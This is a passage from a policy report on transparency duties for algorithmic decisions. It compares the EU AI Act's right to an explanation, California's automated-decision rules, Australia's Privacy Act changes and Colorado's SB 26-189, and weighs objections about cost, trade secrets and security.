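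Error rates are also hard to measure because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The PSA's developers had the same problem with defendants who stayed in jail. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors, for instance by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They also argue that an organisation with no error rates for an important algorithm has failed the most basic test, and that regulators might ban it from using the algorithm. A ban is harsh but reasonable for a large lender, though it would be harder on a small charity that bought its software.

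To compare groups, an organisation must also know which group each person belongs to. EU law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, so an organisation that wants to check for bias could still be unable to. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widens an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions and only if other data won't do. The wider exception doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

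A more basic objection is that nearly every algorithm may set off the trigger, because an imperfect score can rarely satisfy every measure of fairness at once, as the COMPAS dispute showed. The rule would then amount to a general duty to explain one's errors. That might be a good duty to have, but regulators would need staff to sort serious gaps from unavoidable ones.

No government has tried the test. The closest thing to a trial is New York City's hiring law, under which few employers posted audits and the published ratios looked suspiciously good. A bad ratio carried no automatic consequence under that law. If a bad ratio forced a company to disclose its algorithm, the company would be more tempted to make its figures look better, so someone independent would have to check them.

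### The EU's right to an explanation

The newest laws require much less than these proposals. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, gives people the right to obtain from the deploying organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

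It is unclear whether the right applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026. A few days before that, a new European Union regulation postponed much of the law on high-risk systems, including those in these fields, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so formally it has applied since August. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that it therefore has nothing to explain, and a court may have to decide whether that is correct.

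The duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. So even if Article 86 does apply, there may be 16 months in which people have a right to ask about these systems but nobody has to tell them the systems are being used on them.

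The Act does better on exemptions than New York's hiring law. Under the Act, a provider that decides its system isn't high-risk, although it falls within a listed field, must write down why and register the system, while New York's law has no such rule.

### California and Australia

California's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Businesses that already use tools to make these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people before using a tool on them, say which categories of data affect its results, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. People can then ask about the logic behind their own result, and the answer must let them understand how the tool used their data, though businesses may leave out trade secrets. The agency and the state's attorney general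 enforce the rules.

These rules give an affected person the most information of the group, but they leave a large gap by excluding every public agency and any employer whose staff properly review each score. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Employees in California may also want to check what became of SB 947, a 2026 bill on automated decisions at work that followed a similar bill the governor vetoed in October 2025.

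From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act is due to require government agencies and most larger companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses for significant decisions. They will also have to list the kinds of decisions the software makes alone and those it substantially helps to make. The Australian Information Commissioner enforces the Act.

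Disclosing automated decisions in privacy policies may help journalists work out who is using algorithms. It will do little for someone who has lost a benefit, because the policy describes kinds of decisions and gives no reasons for any particular one. These disclosures could also be as uninformative as many Australian agencies' AI statements.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the earlier one's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* warned in May 2026 that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

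Companies must give notice before they use software to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can ask for the software's name and version and the kinds and sources of data it used. They can also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

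The law covers any software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It would cover both companies in the earlier example of rented hiring software, while New York's law covers only one.

The statute doesn't clearly entitle applicants to reasons. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the software's result, but the statute doesn't say that the applicant must have the same access. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the contents of these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules could narrow the gap.

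The law also doesn't cover bail, so it wouldn't reach the PSA, and it exempts technology for preventing fraud, which might exclude a model like Rotterdam's. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy group EPIC, criticises the number of exempt industries and individuals' inability to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. For the first year, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. New York's experience suggests that this won't be enough.

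### Which layers the new laws reach

The table sets out what each law gives to affected people or the public, using the eight layers from the start of the report.

| Layer | EU | California | Australia | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | From December 2027 | Notice before use | In the privacy policy | Notice before use |
| Inputs | Perhaps, as "main elements" | Categories of data | Kinds of data | Kinds and sources, on request |
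| Rule and weights | Main elements of the decision | The logic, minus trade secrets | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |
| Error rates | No | No | No | No |
| Code | No | No | No | No |
| Version history | No | No | No | Version number, on request |
| Staff practice | The AI system's role | How the business used the result | Whether the software decides alone | The software's role |

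None of the four requires replicable disclosure to the public or to the affected person. The EU comes closest, but only for its regulators, who will be able to demand training data once the high-risk rules apply, and source code too if other checks are inconclusive. Colorado makes developers tell their customers about training data and known limitations, but the customers don't have to pass this on.

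The empty row for error rates is the most surprising. Cofone and Strandburg would publish error rates first, because these figures give away no trade secrets and nobody can use them to cheat.

### What disclosure would cost

Cost was one of the main complaints against Colorado's 2024 law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry thought the law would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. The EU similarly attributed its delay to a compliance burden "heavier than expected", partly because technical standards were late.

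The objection has more force for small organisations. If an annual audit cost $100,000 (an invented figure), a lender that decides 50,000 applications a year would pay $2 for each, which it could afford. A housing charity that decides 200 would pay $500 for each, and might reasonably go back to deciding by hand. But most small organisations buy their software. If a developer with 500 customers paid for one audit, the cost would be $200 per customer. The charity would still need simple checks of its own, because local error rates can differ, as the PSA's do.

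Some kinds of disclosure also take little work. Writing down what the algorithm predicts takes an afternoon. An organisation that uses a score to refuse people should know how often the score is wrong, whether or not it has to publish the error rate.

### Innovation and trade secrets

Companies argue that if competitors could copy their formulas, they would have no reason to invest in better ones. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for a good commercial product that its developer sells to many customers, but they think it fails in most other cases. The public has already paid for an algorithm that an agency builds itself, and if the agency commissions one, the price can include the cost of development.

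They also point out that ordinary trade secrets tend to leak, because competitors can buy a product and take it apart. A scoring algorithm stays inside the company, and its results are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own. Secrecy can therefore protect the algorithm for much longer than the original investment justifies.

Buyers can't easily tell a good scoring algorithm from a bad one, even after using it for years. An agency that never learns which of its refusals were wrong may keep paying for the algorithm that produced them. Without published error rates, a vendor can gain more by spending on sales staff than on improving its model. Patents and copyright protect some of the work, and a regulator could delay publication for a few years so the developer can recover its investment. Some vendors might still stop selling to governments, but nobody knows how many.

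### Security

The security objection is that attackers could read published code to find a way in, as the Spanish ministry feared with BOSCO. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Likewise, a benefits program should protect people's records with passwords and encryption keys, which the ministry can keep secret while it publishes the code.

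Old government software often falls short of this standard, and AI tools that search code for flaws make it riskier to publish a badly built program. The same tools also make it easier for the ministry to find the flaws first. A ministry that isn't ready could start with the kind of partial release that Civio offered to accept.

The UK government has long told its departments to publish new source code, but to hold back keys, unannounced policy and fraud detection methods. Fraud detection is the hardest of these exceptions, because a fraud model also determines whose home an investigator visits. A department can keep its fraud detection rules secret and still let an auditor test them and publish the error rates.
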